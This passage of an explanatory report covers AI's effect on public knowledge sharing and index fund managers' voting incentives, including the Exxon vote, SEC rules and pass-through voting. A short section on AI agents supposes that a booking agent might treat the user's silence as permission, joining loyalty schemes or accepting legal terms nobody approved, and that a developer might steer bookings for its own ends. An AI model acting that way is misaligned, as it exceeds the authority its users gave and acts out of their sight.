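Evidence from Wikipedia is thinner. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2025 study, which Acemoglu and Ozdaglar helped write, that found people reading and writing fewer articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Only the drop in writing bears directly on the model, since an unread article is still there for the next person, though fewer readers could mean fewer future writers. Han and colleagues note that Reddit, where people come more for conversation, hasn't had a comparable decline, so people haven't just tired of posting online.

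### Reasoning that has moved out of view

Programmers may still be working things out, but in private. Kallel and El Louadi think this is the hardest problem with the evidence, because public posts would drop whether people had stopped reasoning or had moved their reasoning to private chats and company wikis. A Stack Overflow executive made a similar defence, complaining that predictions of the company's death confuse a change in how people get knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge (Slashdot, *Stack Overflow*, 2026).

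*Coding Alone?* (Jiang, 2026) followed about 38,000 freelance programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and discuss code. Before AI tools spread, a programmer who produced more in a given quarter also tended to take part more in public discussions of other people's code. After mid-2022 that link weakened by about 44%, most of all for asking questions and tracking down faults, which AI can help with directly. Among 237 programmers who also answered a survey, the change was largest for the heaviest users of AI. So programmers kept producing code with less public discussion, but we can't tell from the records how hard they were thinking.

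In the model, general knowledge grows only from what other people can use, so private reasoning adds nothing to it unless it reaches other people some other way.

People could still share knowledge through the AI itself. When someone corrects a chatbot's mistake, the company can use the conversation to train its next model, which may then give other users the right answer. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that the company owns the data. A rival developer or a student could learn from a public answer on Stack Overflow, but neither can read the company's chats. If Kallel and El Louadi are right that AI depends on the stock of public knowledge, its advice should eventually get worse in fields where that stock shrinks. However, coding models have kept improving while people posted far less on Stack Overflow.

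If knowledge comes back to people through AI, the number of AI systems also matters. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a standard model in which people repeatedly adjust their beliefs towards those of the people they listen to. It adds an AI that trains on everyone's beliefs and feeds a summary back. If the AI updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves learning across different settings. AI systems trained on nearby people or a particular topic improve learning in every setting studied, and replacing them with one global system makes people worse at learning about at least one thing.

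This seems to contradict the knowledge-collapse model, where a larger pool is always better, but that model pools fresh signals, each of which contains something new about the world. An AI trained on people's beliefs learns partly from its own earlier answers, repeated by people, and can treat the repetition as agreement. Pooling original observations is therefore very different from having everyone consult a single AI, though both bring knowledge together in one place.

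### Experts who don't learn for themselves

In the knowledge-collapse model, everyone is alike and makes an effort for only one period. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real communities contain several generations, and older experts often teach or maintain standards for the sake of other people. The title refers to the idea, from research on human evolution, that grandmothers past childbearing age helped the young survive. AI advice doesn't remove older experts' reason to do this work, since they weren't doing it to solve their own problems. Even a few of them would keep adding some general knowledge, so the total could no longer fall to zero.

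Reports on online communities differ on whether such experts are staying. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a study by Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland, who tracked 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at a growing rate. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026), a blog post, describes a preprint on seven related communities in which committed regulars hardly changed. But the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by nearly half in the communities where AI answers best.

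Experts may be leaving because a good answer earns less recognition on a quieter site. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest this explanation for their finding that experienced users cut back more on answers than on questions. Most experts learned their skills by doing the kind of work that newcomers now give to AI. So even if Robbins's older generation stays, it would only delay the decline unless somebody trains its successors.

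### What could play the part of a price

A market for data could reward people for adding to general knowledge. OpenAI made deals with Stack Overflow and Reddit for their content, and Stack Overflow advertises licences to its archive for improving AI. If fresh answers become scarce, AI developers should be willing to pay more for them, much as an investor gains more from research when other investors do less of it. Companies already seek data that the internet lacks. Han and colleagues describe gig-work platforms, such as Instawork, that find people to wear headband cameras while cooking and cleaning so that robots can learn from the footage.

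This works less smoothly than a share price. When a developer licenses an archive, the money goes to the company that runs the site, not to the volunteers who wrote the answers. Developers also need to know what their models are missing before they can pay for it. Knowledge that a developer buys for its own use improves its AI but doesn't become public. Kallel and El Louadi suggest rewarding people directly, for example by giving them free access to AI in return for data or corrections, or by crediting contributions that others have checked.

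Employers could also pay for expertise itself. Robbins proposes that senior people in fields such as medicine and law check AI output over long periods, with the authority to turn the mistakes they find into better standards and documentation. If experts become scarce, their pay should rise and attract more people to the work. But training a doctor takes years, so new experts could arrive long after the shortage begins. Employers also might not notice the shortage while the AI's answers still look good.

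AI that does original research would get around the problem of paying people. The basic model assumes that AI produces no general knowledge, and Kallel and El Louadi consider this its weakest assumption. They cite AlphaFold, which predicted the structures of proteins and gave biologists results that they could all use. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for such discoveries in an extension, where AI adds an amount S to general knowledge in every period:

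X(t+1)⁻¹ = (X(t) + λE(t) + S)⁻¹ + Σ²

Even a small S makes a large difference. In the example above, if S is 1, about a twentieth of what people added before AI, and AI accuracy is 8, X settles at 1.87 instead of 0.60, and the long-run payoff is 0.83 instead of 0.56. More accurate advice still reduces general knowledge for any given S, but can no longer eliminate it.

In mathematics, Acemoglu and colleagues also mention an AI search that found faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers), and AI systems that prove theorems with the help of software that checks each step. The assumption that AI produces no general knowledge is therefore wrong for at least part of mathematics. Acemoglu and colleagues would expect it to fail there first because a computer can check the answer, whereas in medicine, finding out whether an idea is right may take a trial lasting years.

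People may learn less from being given a correct proof than from finding it themselves, especially if the proof is too long for anyone to follow. The knowledge model does not distinguish between having a result and understanding it, because it treats general knowledge as a single quantity that everyone can use equally well.

Programming is closer to mathematics than to medicine, because an AI can often run a program to see whether a fix works. It could discover much of what programmers used to work out on Stack Overflow. But a fix becomes shared knowledge only if someone publishes it, and a user whose program now works has little reason to publish it.

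## How index fund managers use votes that come with other people's money

Savers who buy an index fund also hand over their shareholder votes, often without having heard of a shareholder meeting. The fund manager decides how to vote and how much work to put into it, but a company's bad decisions lower the value of the savers' money.

### Why the vote comes with the fund

Savers in an index fund own pieces of the fund, while the fund itself owns the company shares and the votes that come with them. The fund hires a manager to invest its money, and the manager normally gets the votes too, even if the contract doesn't mention them. The SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, issued in December 2026, repeats the agency's 2003 position that a client who hands over general discretion can hand over the votes by implication.

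Griffin argues in *Mass Corporate Governance* that this arrangement owes more to legal history than to anyone's skill at voting. Fund managers used to vote rarely, mostly when a lot of money was at stake and their votes might change the result. In 2003 the SEC began requiring funds to disclose their votes, and treated voting as part of a manager's duty to clients. Managers responded by voting on almost everything. A few years later the SEC approved stock exchange rules that stopped brokers from voting on most matters without their customers' instructions. As a result, BlackRock votes for someone who buys its fund of 500 companies, while someone who buys the same 500 companies through the broker Robinhood keeps the votes. The SEC apparently meant both rules to protect investors from the people handling their money.

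Griffin also finds it odd to ask index funds to vote. People buy them because they doubt that anyone can pick the better companies, yet the manager must then judge which directors and policies make a company better. This objection is a little too strong. To beat the market, an investor has to know something that share prices don't already reflect, but a manager can recognise a bad board even when everyone else has noticed it too.

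Shareholders elect the directors, usually from a list the existing board has drawn up. They also vote on executives' pay, on mergers, and on proposals from other shareholders. ExxonMobil (2021) announced, for example, that its shareholders had backed two proposals for reports on lobbying, and that the board would reconsider both. *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026) reports that shareholders submitted 789 proposals in 2026, down from 951 in 2025. In *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), the SEC proposes to leave shareholder proposals to state law and companies' own rules.

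The Big Three cast roughly a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies, which is enough to decide many contests. Suppose a fraction x of the other shareholders' votes supports a proposal that needs a simple majority. If the Big Three all vote yes, the proposal gets 0.25 + 0.75x of the votes and passes when x is more than a third. If they all vote no, it gets 0.75x and passes only when x is more than two thirds. So if the Big Three vote alike, they decide the result whenever other shareholders' support is between a third and two thirds.

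### What a manager earns from a good vote

Suppose a manager's index funds hold 8% of a $50 billion company, a stake worth $4 billion. The manager presses the company to change something, and the change makes the company 1% more valuable. If the stake is s, the company's value V, the improvement g and the yearly fee f, then

clients' gain = s × V × g = 8% × $50 billion × 1% = $40 million

manager's gain per year = f × clients' gain = 0.05% × $40 million = $20,000

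Even if the clients left that money in the funds for 20 years, the manager would collect only about $400,000 from it (ignoring growth and discounting). If the campaign cost $1 million, the manager would lose money on it, even though it would be an excellent deal for the clients.

The owners of the other 92% of the company gain $460 million without paying anything. One of them may be a rival index manager with its own 8%, whose clients get the same $40 million. The first manager can't attract those clients with better returns, because both funds track the same index. It could charge its own clients for the campaign, but index fund savers choose largely on price, so some would move to the rival.

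An active manager with a much smaller stake can have a stronger incentive. At the average active fee of 0.64%, a 1% stake in the same company would bring in an extra $32,000 a year. An active manager that owns an unusually large amount of the company also outperforms its competitors when the share price rises, which helps it attract clients.

The Big Three's spending on stewardship, the industry's word for monitoring companies and voting, fits this arithmetic. According to Harvard Magazine's *Passive Corporate Governance*, Bebchuk and Hirst estimated that BlackRock spent less than four days of staff time and less than $5,000 a year for each billion dollars invested in a company. Vanguard and State Street each spent less than half as much money. A fee of 0.05% on $1 billion brings in $500,000, so even BlackRock would be spending under 1% of that fee on stewardship.

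### Reasons to make an effort anyway

The $20,000 may be too low. *Corporate governance in the presence of active and passive delegated investment* (Corum, Malenko and Malenko, 2023) cites an estimate by Jonathan and Katharina Lewellen that when a typical holding of one of the five largest index managers rises by 1%, the manager earns an extra $133,000 a year in fees. Activist investors, who buy shares to change a company, earn an extra $520,400, so the index managers' incentive is about a quarter as large. At a fee of 0.05%, a holding would have to be worth about $27 billion to produce $133,000, so the estimate presumably reflects some very large holdings, higher fees on other funds, or the clients whom good returns attract.

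Scale also helps. Suppose a manager with $5 trillion in shares writes a voting policy that makes every company worth 0.1% more. Its clients gain $5 billion, and the manager gains $2.5 million a year, enough to pay for a small team. Applying the policy to 3,000 companies costs little more than applying it to one. Managers therefore have a good reason to write general rules, but much less reason to study any particular company. Griffin calls the result "mass corporate governance", meaning a high volume of standard votes that take little account of how companies differ.

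Index managers also can't sell their shares in a badly run company while it remains in the index, so they can protect their clients only by voting and talking to its executives. Fisch, Hamdani and Solomon, law professors who defend index funds' record as shareholders, add that index funds compete with active funds for savers' money. An active manager can avoid weak companies, so an index manager who gets those companies to improve removes one reason to choose an active fund.

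Sharpe's arithmetic weakens the argument that competition with active funds gives index fund managers a reason to improve companies, because anything that makes companies more valuable raises the average active return just as much. Improving companies might still draw savers away from bonds or bank accounts, but that is a weaker incentive.

Bebchuk, one of the managers' main critics, accepts that they are under public scrutiny and want a reputation as good stewards. But a manager can also damage its reputation by offending executives or politicians. Some managers also run companies' pension plans, and *Do Index Funds Monitor?* (Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues, 2018) mentions earlier studies in which fund managers sided with executives more often at companies whose pension plans they ran.

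### Whether index funds should vote

Bebchuk and Hirst think index managers are "excessively deferential" to company executives. They found that in votes on executive pay from 2012 to 2018, the Big Three voted no between a third and a half as often as the largest active managers. The Big Three also paid little attention to companies that were doing badly unless an activist hedge fund had already targeted them. Bebchuk would let managers charge investors for stewardship and have them set up a joint research service to spot failing companies. Sharing the cost among rivals would reduce free-riding.

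Dorothy Lund, another law professor, starts from similar incentives and concludes in *The Case Against Passive Shareholder Voting* (2018) that index funds shouldn't vote. Any improvement at a company equally helps every fund that tracks the index, so managers will rely on cheap general rules that may suit a particular company badly. If index funds didn't vote, better-informed shareholders would have more say. For example, if index funds held a quarter of the votes and abstained, a shareholder with 6% of the votes would have 8%. But executives who own shares would gain too, and a founder with 30% would have 40%. Whether abstaining helps therefore depends on who else owns the company.

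Other scholars consider index funds useful monitors. John Bogle, Vanguard's founder, once called them "the best hope for corporate governance", because their investors save for decades and care about a company's long-term results. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware's supreme court, wants the managers to use their power more. He criticises them for deferring to companies on political spending, and has recommended Bogle's idea of requiring 75% of a company's shareholders to approve such spending. Strine may be right about political spending, but savers don't choose index funds to settle that question.

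### Two studies of the same line

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about how index funds affect companies. In papers from 2016 and 2019, Appel, Gormley and Keim used the cutoff between the Russell 1000 and Russell 2000 indexes to measure the effect. They found that companies with more passive ownership had more independent directors and fewer takeover defences, and that activists succeeded more often at those companies. Heath and colleagues used the same cutoff and found that more index ownership led to less independent boards and to executive pay that depended less on the share price.

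The best evidence in Heath and colleagues' paper comes from comparing how index funds and active funds voted at the same company in the same year, so differences between companies can't explain the results. This comparison doesn't use the Russell line. When the executives and Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), a firm that advises investors on voting, agreed, both kinds of fund voted alike. When they disagreed, index funds were 10.1 percentage points more likely to side with the executives. On votes about pay, the gap was 11.4 points. Index funds with the lowest fees supported executives most, as we would expect from the arithmetic above.

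If funds that cast a quarter of the votes are 10.1 points more likely to support executives, the executives' average support rises by about 2.5 points. But a large manager usually votes all its funds the same way, so in any one contest the effect could be zero or could decide the outcome.

Index managers often reply that they press companies for changes in private, and vote with executives because the company has already made those changes. Vanguard reported discussions with nearly 900 companies in one year. Heath and colleagues point out that such bargains could explain why index funds vote for executives' own proposals, but hardly why they also side with executives against proposals from other shareholders. And if managers were settling disputes in advance, the number of disputed proposals should have fallen after index ownership rose, but it didn't. This is fairly good evidence against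 the managers' reply, though private talks could still affect matters that never reach a vote.

Votes for executives aren't necessarily bad, since ISS can be wrong, so the effects on companies matter. The two teams disagree about those effects, partly because they studied different years. Heath and colleagues used index changes after 2006, when index funds owned more stock and the index provider had changed its rules for moving companies between indexes.

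Their method also avoids a problem in some earlier studies. Researchers can't see the exact market values FTSE Russell used for its ranking, so they estimate them. Suppose they estimate that two companies are both worth $2 billion, but one is in the Russell 1000 and the other in the Russell 2000. The first was probably worth more in FTSE Russell's figures. The companies then differ in size as well as in who owns them, and larger companies may have different boards for reasons unrelated to index funds.

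But some of Heath and colleagues' own results are surprisingly large. After index ownership rose, the link between top executives' pay and the share price weakened by 43%, and their total pay rose by 56%, mostly in cash. In Heath and Ringgenberg's paper with Coles on share prices, crossing the line between indexes changed index funds' stake by only one or two percent of a company's shares. So small a change in ownership seems unlikely to have raised pay by half on its own, so changing index may affect executives' pay in other ways too.

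### Whose shares the index funds replace

Corum and colleagues offer another explanation for the disagreement. In their model, savers can put money in an active fund, an index fund, or neither. Fund managers then decide how much effort to put into improving companies, and they put in more when they have a larger stake or charge a higher fee. Individual shareholders make no effort. More index ownership can therefore help a company if index funds replace individual shareholders, but harm it if they replace active funds.

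Suppose, for simplicity, that managers' effort is proportional to what they gain from it, and that active funds own 20% of a company and index funds own 10%. If the company's value rises by $1 million, active managers earn an extra $1,280 a year (20% × $1 million × 0.64%) and index managers earn an extra $50.

| Change in ownership | Active funds' stake | Index funds' stake | Active fee | Managers' combined gain per year |
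|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% | 0.64% | $1,330 |
| Index funds replace individuals | 20% | 20% | 0.64% | $1,380 |
| Index funds replace active funds | 10% | 20% | 0.64% | $740 |
| Index funds replace individuals and active funds cut fees | 20% | 20% | 0.60% | $1,300 |

Fund managers have slightly more incentive to improve the company when index funds replace individual shareholders, but nearly half as much when index funds replace active funds. A small fall in active funds' fees is enough to cancel the benefit of replacing individuals. In the full model, the benefit can still outweigh the effect of lower fees if enough new money comes in.

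According to Corum and colleagues, active ownership did not show a matching change in the studies that found better governance (the way shareholders and directors oversee a company), but it fell significantly in the studies that found worse governance. So Appel's and Heath's teams could both be right about the companies they studied. Neither team's results would show what decades of indexing have done to the whole market, because when a company changes index, its owners change but the funds' fees and total size stay the same.

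How the growth of indexing affects corporate governance across the whole market depends on why indexing grew. If workplace pension plans and ETFs make index funds easier to buy, the funds attract savers who had kept out of funds and use their money to buy shares from individuals. Governance improves until few such savers are left and index funds start taking money mainly from active funds. If indexing grows because active managers run out of profitable trades, index funds take money from active funds from the start, and governance gets worse.

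The recent American figures look more like the harmful case. Between 2015 and 2025, index funds' share of the US market rose from 11% to 19%, active funds' share fell from 18% to 11%, and everyone else's hardly changed. If we apply the 2025 average fees to both years, the calculation in the table gives $1,207 for 2015 and $799 for 2025, a fall of about a third. This probably exaggerates the loss, because studying a company has a fixed cost, and three managers who share most of the 19% can afford it more easily than hundreds of active funds that share 11%. The figures also leave out index funds' growth before 2015, which may have drawn in more new savers.

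The model also implies that savers can't easily have both low fees and attentive managers, because lower fees give managers less reason to look after savers' money.

### The Exxon vote

In December 2020 a new investment firm called Engine No. 1 announced that it would nominate four directors to the board of the oil company ExxonMobil. According to NYU Stern's *The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil* (2021), Exxon's chief executive kept receiving larger stock awards and planned to carry on as before. Engine No. 1 argued that Exxon needed a credible plan for the move away from fossil fuels, and that having one would benefit shareholders.

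LexBlog reported that Engine No. 1 owned about $50 million of Exxon, which was worth more than $250 billion. That was a stake of about 0.02%. If the campaign had raised Exxon's value by 1%, the firm would have gained $500,000 on its shares, while all shareholders together would have gained $2.5 billion. The publicity may have been worth more than the shares to a firm six months old. To win, it needed the votes of much larger investors, including BlackRock, Exxon's second-largest shareholder.

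At ExxonMobil's annual meeting in May 2021, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street each backed some of Engine No. 1's nominees (Prentice and Kerber, 2026, *US SEC will not pursue charges against climate group, warns of disclosure*). The nominees won three of the twelve board seats, according to the final results (ExxonMobil, 2021).

The vote showed that index managers don't always defer to executives. It also fits Appel and colleagues' finding that activists do better where passive ownership is high, because an activist can do the research and index managers then only have to decide whether to agree. But Exxon was an unusual case. Heath and colleagues cite a study of contested elections in which active funds supported the challengers significantly more often than index funds did.

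Millions of people owned Exxon shares through index funds they had bought for retirement. The fund managers had not asked them what they wanted. Some would have wanted a cleaner company, others would have cared only about returns, and others would have thought the managers should not take sides over climate change. Republican politicians, often from states that produce oil and gas, accused the managers of using savers' money for social causes and suggested that the managers had broken antitrust law.

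### Who counts as passive

Passive investors who own more than 5% of a company can disclose their stake on a short form, Schedule 13G. Those who want to influence who controls the company must file Schedule 13D, which requires much more disclosure. Index managers own more than 5% of so many companies that they depend on the short form. Of the Schedule 13D filings that Heath and colleagues could match to individual funds, none came from an index fund.

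For years, investors relied on SEC guidance about which topics, such as pay, they could safely raise with executives (White & Case, *Under pressure*). In February 2025 the SEC's staff changed the test from what an investor discusses to how hard it pushes. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Shareholder engagement by investors can trigger requirement to convert* (2025) explains that an investor may still tell executives its views and how they affect its votes, but may lose the right to file the short form if it presses them to adopt a specific policy. The clearest danger is threatening to vote against directors unless they comply, as the title of *New CDI Jeopardizes 13G Eligibility for Investors “Influencing” Through Director Votes* (2025) indicates. BlackRock and Vanguard temporarily cut back their meetings with companies, Almazora reports. In September 2026 the SEC clarified that routine discussions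 were safe.

On 7 October 2026, the SEC published its report on the Exxon vote. *SEC’s Closed Climate Probe Has Lessons for Asset Managers* (Hunter, 2026) describes the investigation. BlackRock and State Street had belonged to Climate Action 100+, an investor coalition that pressed companies to reduce emissions. In April 2021 the coalition changed its rules so that it could flag director elections to members, and it then flagged Exxon's. After the vote, the head of Ceres, a non-profit that helps run the coalition, wrote in an email to BlackRock, "Your votes helped to change the course of history."

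The SEC wanted to know whether the investors had formed a group. Investors who together own more than 5% of a company and agree to act together in voting must file the long form, even if the agreement isn't explicit. Voting the same way isn't enough to make them a group, but if a coalition singles out an election and its members lobby each other and then vote alike, the SEC could treat this as evidence of an agreement. BlackRock had declared when it joined that it would decide its own votes. Under the SEC's reasoning, that declaration protects it only if it actually did so.

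The SEC found no violations, but expressed "serious concerns" about some managers' conduct. An official told the Financial Times that the investors "came very close to not being passive". Hedgeweek's *SEC warns asset managers over activist campaign coordination* notes that the investigation also covered Vanguard, which never joined the coalition. The SEC had only two members at the time, both Republicans, and was already trying to reduce shareholders' influence over companies. The emails and the changed coalition rules are matters of fact, but it is therefore partly a political judgement how close the managers came to breaking the rules.

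This will probably make fund managers more deferential, because a manager who expects to earn $20,000 a year from improving a company won't risk much legal trouble to do it. Bebchuk's joint research service could also look like the kind of coordination the SEC warned about, especially if it recommended how to vote.

In its December guidance, the SEC went further and told index fund managers that they don't have to vote at all. A manager can agree with a client to cast no votes, to only abstain, or to vote only on certain matters such as mergers. It can also copy the proportions in which other shareholders vote, which leaves the result the same as if it hadn't voted. According to a working paper that the SEC cites, about 3% of meetings would have too few votes to be valid if index funds didn't take part, but abstentions count towards the minimum.

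These agreements need the client's informed consent. But the client is legally the fund, and its board consents on its behalf. A saver could lose a vote they didn't know they had, through an agreement they never saw. (Some managers have begun to let savers choose a voting policy, with results that the next section covers.)

### Influence that comes with an AI agent

People who use an AI agent to book hotels let it choose their room. If millions use the same agent, its developer also gains influence over hotels, because it can affect which ones receive a great deal of money. The users didn't ask the developer to take on that influence, just as savers didn't ask BlackRock to vote on Exxon's directors.

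The developer might use this influence too little. Suppose a hotel chain adds a $10 nightly fee at check-out, and an agent's users book a million nights there each year. Persuading the chain to drop the fee would save those users $10 million a year. A developer that charges a flat subscription would gain nothing directly, and one that takes a 5% commission on everything guests pay would lose $500,000. If the chain dropped the fee for everyone, users of rival agents would benefit too.

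The comparison with index funds only partly holds here, because an agent can take its users' business elsewhere, such as to hotels that don't charge the fee. The savings then go to the agent's own users, and its developer can advertise them. Free-riding should therefore be a smaller problem for AI developers than for index managers, at least where users can tell that they saved money.

Agents can also influence a market without anyone intending it. In Bansal and colleagues' simulated market, the agents took the first offer, which rewarded businesses for replying quickly, though none of the customers had asked for that. An index manager's general voting rules influence companies in a similar way, except that the rules are written down and executives can read them.

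A developer could also use its influence to benefit itself, for instance by sending guests to hotels that buy its software, or to promote a cause its users disagree about. After the Exxon vote, critics could look up how each manager had voted because funds have to disclose their votes. An agent's bookings leave no similar public record unless the developer publishes one, and a user who sees only their own bookings would struggle to detect a pattern.

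Shareholder voting already involves AI tools, so a vote can pass from savers to a fund, then to its manager, and then partly to software. This might ease the incentive problem. If software cut the cost of studying a company from $5,000 to $50, even a gain of $20,000 a year would justify a careful look at every company in the index. But cheaper research would not give the manager any more reason to confront executives about what it found.

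When a contract doesn't mention voting, a fund manager can have implied authority to vote, along with legal duties of care and loyalty when using it. Instructions to AI agents also leave choices unmentioned. "Book me a hotel in Leeds" doesn't settle whether the agent may join a loyalty scheme, give out a phone number or accept terms that rule out a lawsuit. An agent that treats silence as permission takes on similar authority without those legal duties. A developer could instead limit the agent to the booking and make it ask about anything else, much as a fund can limit its manager's voting to mergers.

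## What happened when savers were offered their votes back

After years of complaints that a few index fund managers were voting on climate change and executive pay with other people's money, the managers began offering some of those votes back. BlackRock launched a programme for large clients in January 2022, and Vanguard and State Street followed with programmes for ordinary savers in 2023. Few savers have accepted the offer, and most of those who accepted have handed their votes to a different delegate.

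### Four arrangements

Pass-through voting lets a fund's investors direct the votes on their part of the fund's shares. Savers at Vanguard pick a policy from a short menu instead of voting on each proposal, and that policy applies to every company the fund holds until they change it. Before a meeting, the manager works out how much of the fund belongs to savers who picked each policy, and splits the votes to match. If a fund holds 10 million shares in a company, and savers with 3% of the fund's money picked a policy that means voting for a proposal, the manager casts 300,000 votes for it on their behalf. The manager votes the shares of savers who didn't pick a policy as it thinks best.

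In mirror voting, the manager copies the other shareholders. If 60% of their votes support a proposal, the fund casts 60% of its votes for it. Hu, Bishop and Partnoy (2026) find in *Mirror Voting* that this would have changed less than half a percent of results. Following the executives or the firms that sell voting advice would have changed far more, especially on contentious proposals. But Hu and colleagues don't claim that mirror voting is the best reform.

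Atkinson and Macey (2026) argue in *Mirroring the Market* that mirror voting is not neutral. It can change a result, for example, when some shares go unvoted, because a merger often needs the support of a majority of all shares, including those whose owners don't vote. Suppose index funds own 25% of a company, other shareholders vote 55% of the shares, and nobody votes the remaining 20%. If 70% of the other voters support a merger, they supply 38.5% of all shares, and the merger fails if the index funds abstain. If the funds mirror the other voters, they cast 70% of their own votes in favor, which adds 17.5% of all shares, and the merger passes with 56%.

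In the third arrangement, the fund's board and its manager agree between themselves to abstain. The fourth is for people who own shares directly instead of through a fund. They give a company a standing instruction to vote their shares as its board recommends at every meeting until they opt out.

### How many savers took part

Vanguard's programme had 507,000 participants with $151 billion in 2026, up from 82,000 with $9 billion a year earlier (Vanguard, 2026). The 2026 participants held 3.8% of the roughly $4 trillion the programme covers, and made up about 2.3% of the nearly 22 million eligible investors reported on Vanguard's *Investor Choice* page.

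Some of the growth came from offering the choice to more people. VISTA Today's *Vanguard Adds Three New Funds, Including Vanguard 500 Index Fund* (2025) reports that the 2026 expansion would double the number of eligible investors to about 20 million and raise eligible assets from $1 trillion to over $3 trillion. These figures imply that about 0.8% of eligible investors and 0.9% of eligible money took part in 2025. The number of participants rose sixfold, but the share of eligible investors who took part only about tripled.

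Employers and other retirement plan sponsors also account for some of it. Nearly 80 of them now take part, on behalf of more than a million plan members. Vanguard can't be counting these members individually, because there are twice as many of them as participants. The average participant's holding also rose from about $110,000 to $298,000, which suggests that some very large accounts joined. When an employer picks the policy, the choice only moves from the fund manager to the employer, so the plan member doesn't get a vote back.

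Savers seem keener in surveys. In an Ipsos survey of 914 investors for Vanguard, which Almazora reports, 85% said it was important for managers to consider their preferences when voting, and 55% expressed strong interest in programmes like this one. But saying so in a survey takes little effort, and someone can want a manager to consider their views without wanting to choose a policy. Choosing also brings very little reward, since a saver with $100,000 in a fund that tracks a $50 trillion index has one five-hundred-millionth of the votes at each company.

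Inconvenience probably explains part of the gap too. In October 2025, Vanguard expected participation to pass 10% among clients who held the eligible funds directly with the company, many times the overall rate (Vanguard, 2025). Savers who held Vanguard funds through another firm's brokerage account had more trouble signing up until March 2026, when Vanguard let them enrol through ProxyVote.com, a website that many shareholders already use for voting (Vanguard, 2026). This may have contributed to the jump in 2026, but the programme also added its largest fund that year, so the two effects are hard to separate.

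Take-up at BlackRock is much higher. According to BlackRock, its index share funds and accounts hold $8.79 trillion, of which $3.96 trillion is eligible. Clients with $923 billion, or 23% of the eligible money, take part. At first, most eligible clients were institutions such as pension funds, which have staff to handle voting and often have a duty to consider it. Even so, the fraction has hardly changed since the programme was new, when Markets Media's *BlackRock Expands Voting Choice to More Clients* reported $530 billion, or about a quarter of eligible assets.

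State Street Global Advisors offers up to 11 outside voting policies covering about $1.9 trillion. It reported a 63% rise in use by American fund investors in early 2025, but the take-up rate can't be calculated without a starting figure.

### What they chose

Every option on Vanguard's menu leaves the decision to someone else. Participants can follow the company's board, the other shareholders, Vanguard's own policy for the fund, or a policy written by Glass Lewis or Egan-Jones, two proxy advisers that sell research and voting recommendations. The Glass Lewis policy gives weight to environmental, social and governance (ESG) concerns.

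| Policy (share of participating money) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the company's board | 17% | 30% | 24% | 38% |
| Glass Lewis ESG | 45% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| Egan-Jones Wealth-Focused | not offered | not offered | 23% | 22% |
| The fund's own policy | 36% | 43% | 35% | 28% |
| Don't vote | 2% | 2% | removed | removed |
| Mirror other shareholders | not offered | not offered | 1% | 1% |

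The most popular choice in 2026 gives the vote to the company's board, which shareholder votes are supposed to keep in check. Savers with 28% of the enrolled money chose the fund's own policy, which they would have got by doing nothing. The other 72%, about $109 billion, is 2.7% of the eligible money, so Vanguard's funds still vote more than 97% of the eligible money by their own policies.

The menu affected the results. When Vanguard added the Egan-Jones policy in 2025, it drew nearly a quarter of the money in its first year, and the shares of the other main policies all fell. Some savers had presumably wanted a policy like it before but couldn't choose one. At least nine-tenths of the money in 2026 was new to the programme, so the rise in support for boards mostly reflects who joined, and could have happened with few earlier participants changing their minds. Choices also varied with age.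 Among savers with accounts at Vanguard, 38% of those under 30 chose the ESG policy, compared with 16% of those aged 62 to 80.

### When a choice leaves savers better off

Malenko and Malenko (2025) show in *Voting Choice* that savers as a group can be worse off when they are offered their votes back, even though each is free to ignore the offer. In their model, a proposal affects every saver's wealth in the same way, but savers also like or dislike it for reasons of their own, such as its effect on the environment. The fund manager has some information about the effect on wealth. Each saver either leaves the vote with the manager or keeps it.

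If savers all want the same thing, letting them choose whether to vote works better than making them all delegate or making them all vote. Those who know little leave the vote with the manager, while a pension fund that knows a local industry can vote using what it knows. Compulsory voting would add many uninformed votes. The INDEX Act, a bill reintroduced in Congress in 2025, comes close to compulsory voting because it would require passive funds to collect instructions from their investors.

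Giving savers a choice can do harm when their tastes differ. Suppose three savers have equal stakes, and a proposal is equally likely to make each of them $10 richer or $10 poorer (all figures are invented). The manager can correctly tell which 80% of the time. If the manager votes on everyone's behalf, each saver gains 0.5 × 0.8 × $10 − 0.5 × 0.2 × $10 = $3 on average.

Now suppose each saver also has a personal feeling about the proposal, equally likely to be worth $8 for or against it. When the manager recommends a yes, the expected gain in wealth is 0.8 × $10 − 0.2 × $10 = $6, which isn't enough to change the mind of someone who dislikes the proposal by $8. So everyone keeps their vote and follows their own feelings, and the proposal passes when at least two of them like it. There is a 1/8 chance that all three like it, for a combined gain of $24, and a 3/8 chance that two like it and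 one doesn't, for a net gain of $8. The average gain is $6 in total, or $2 each, and the manager's information goes unused. Each saver acted sensibly, but they would have gained $3 each if none had been allowed to choose. Adding more savers makes the loss worse, because their feelings cancel out more closely while the unused information would have helped them all.

Malenko and Malenko find that the damage from offering savers a choice depends on who holds strong views. If only people at the extremes become more extreme, moderate savers keep delegating and the manager's information still influences the vote. If moderates also develop strong views, too few votes stay with the manager, and savers may do better when they all have to delegate. A manager with fewer votes also has less reason to do research, which gives savers less reason to delegate, so delegation can break down even among savers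 who want the same things. The manager may still offer the choice because it stops unhappy clients from taking their money elsewhere.

Under 3% of the eligible money has left Vanguard's policies, so this loss of information must be small so far. It could be larger at BlackRock, although the institutions that take part there may be well informed themselves. In the model, picking a policy also counts as the saver's own vote. But a saver who picks a proxy adviser's policy may get the benefit of that firm's research, in which case less information would be lost than in the example.

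### How proxy advisers came to write the options

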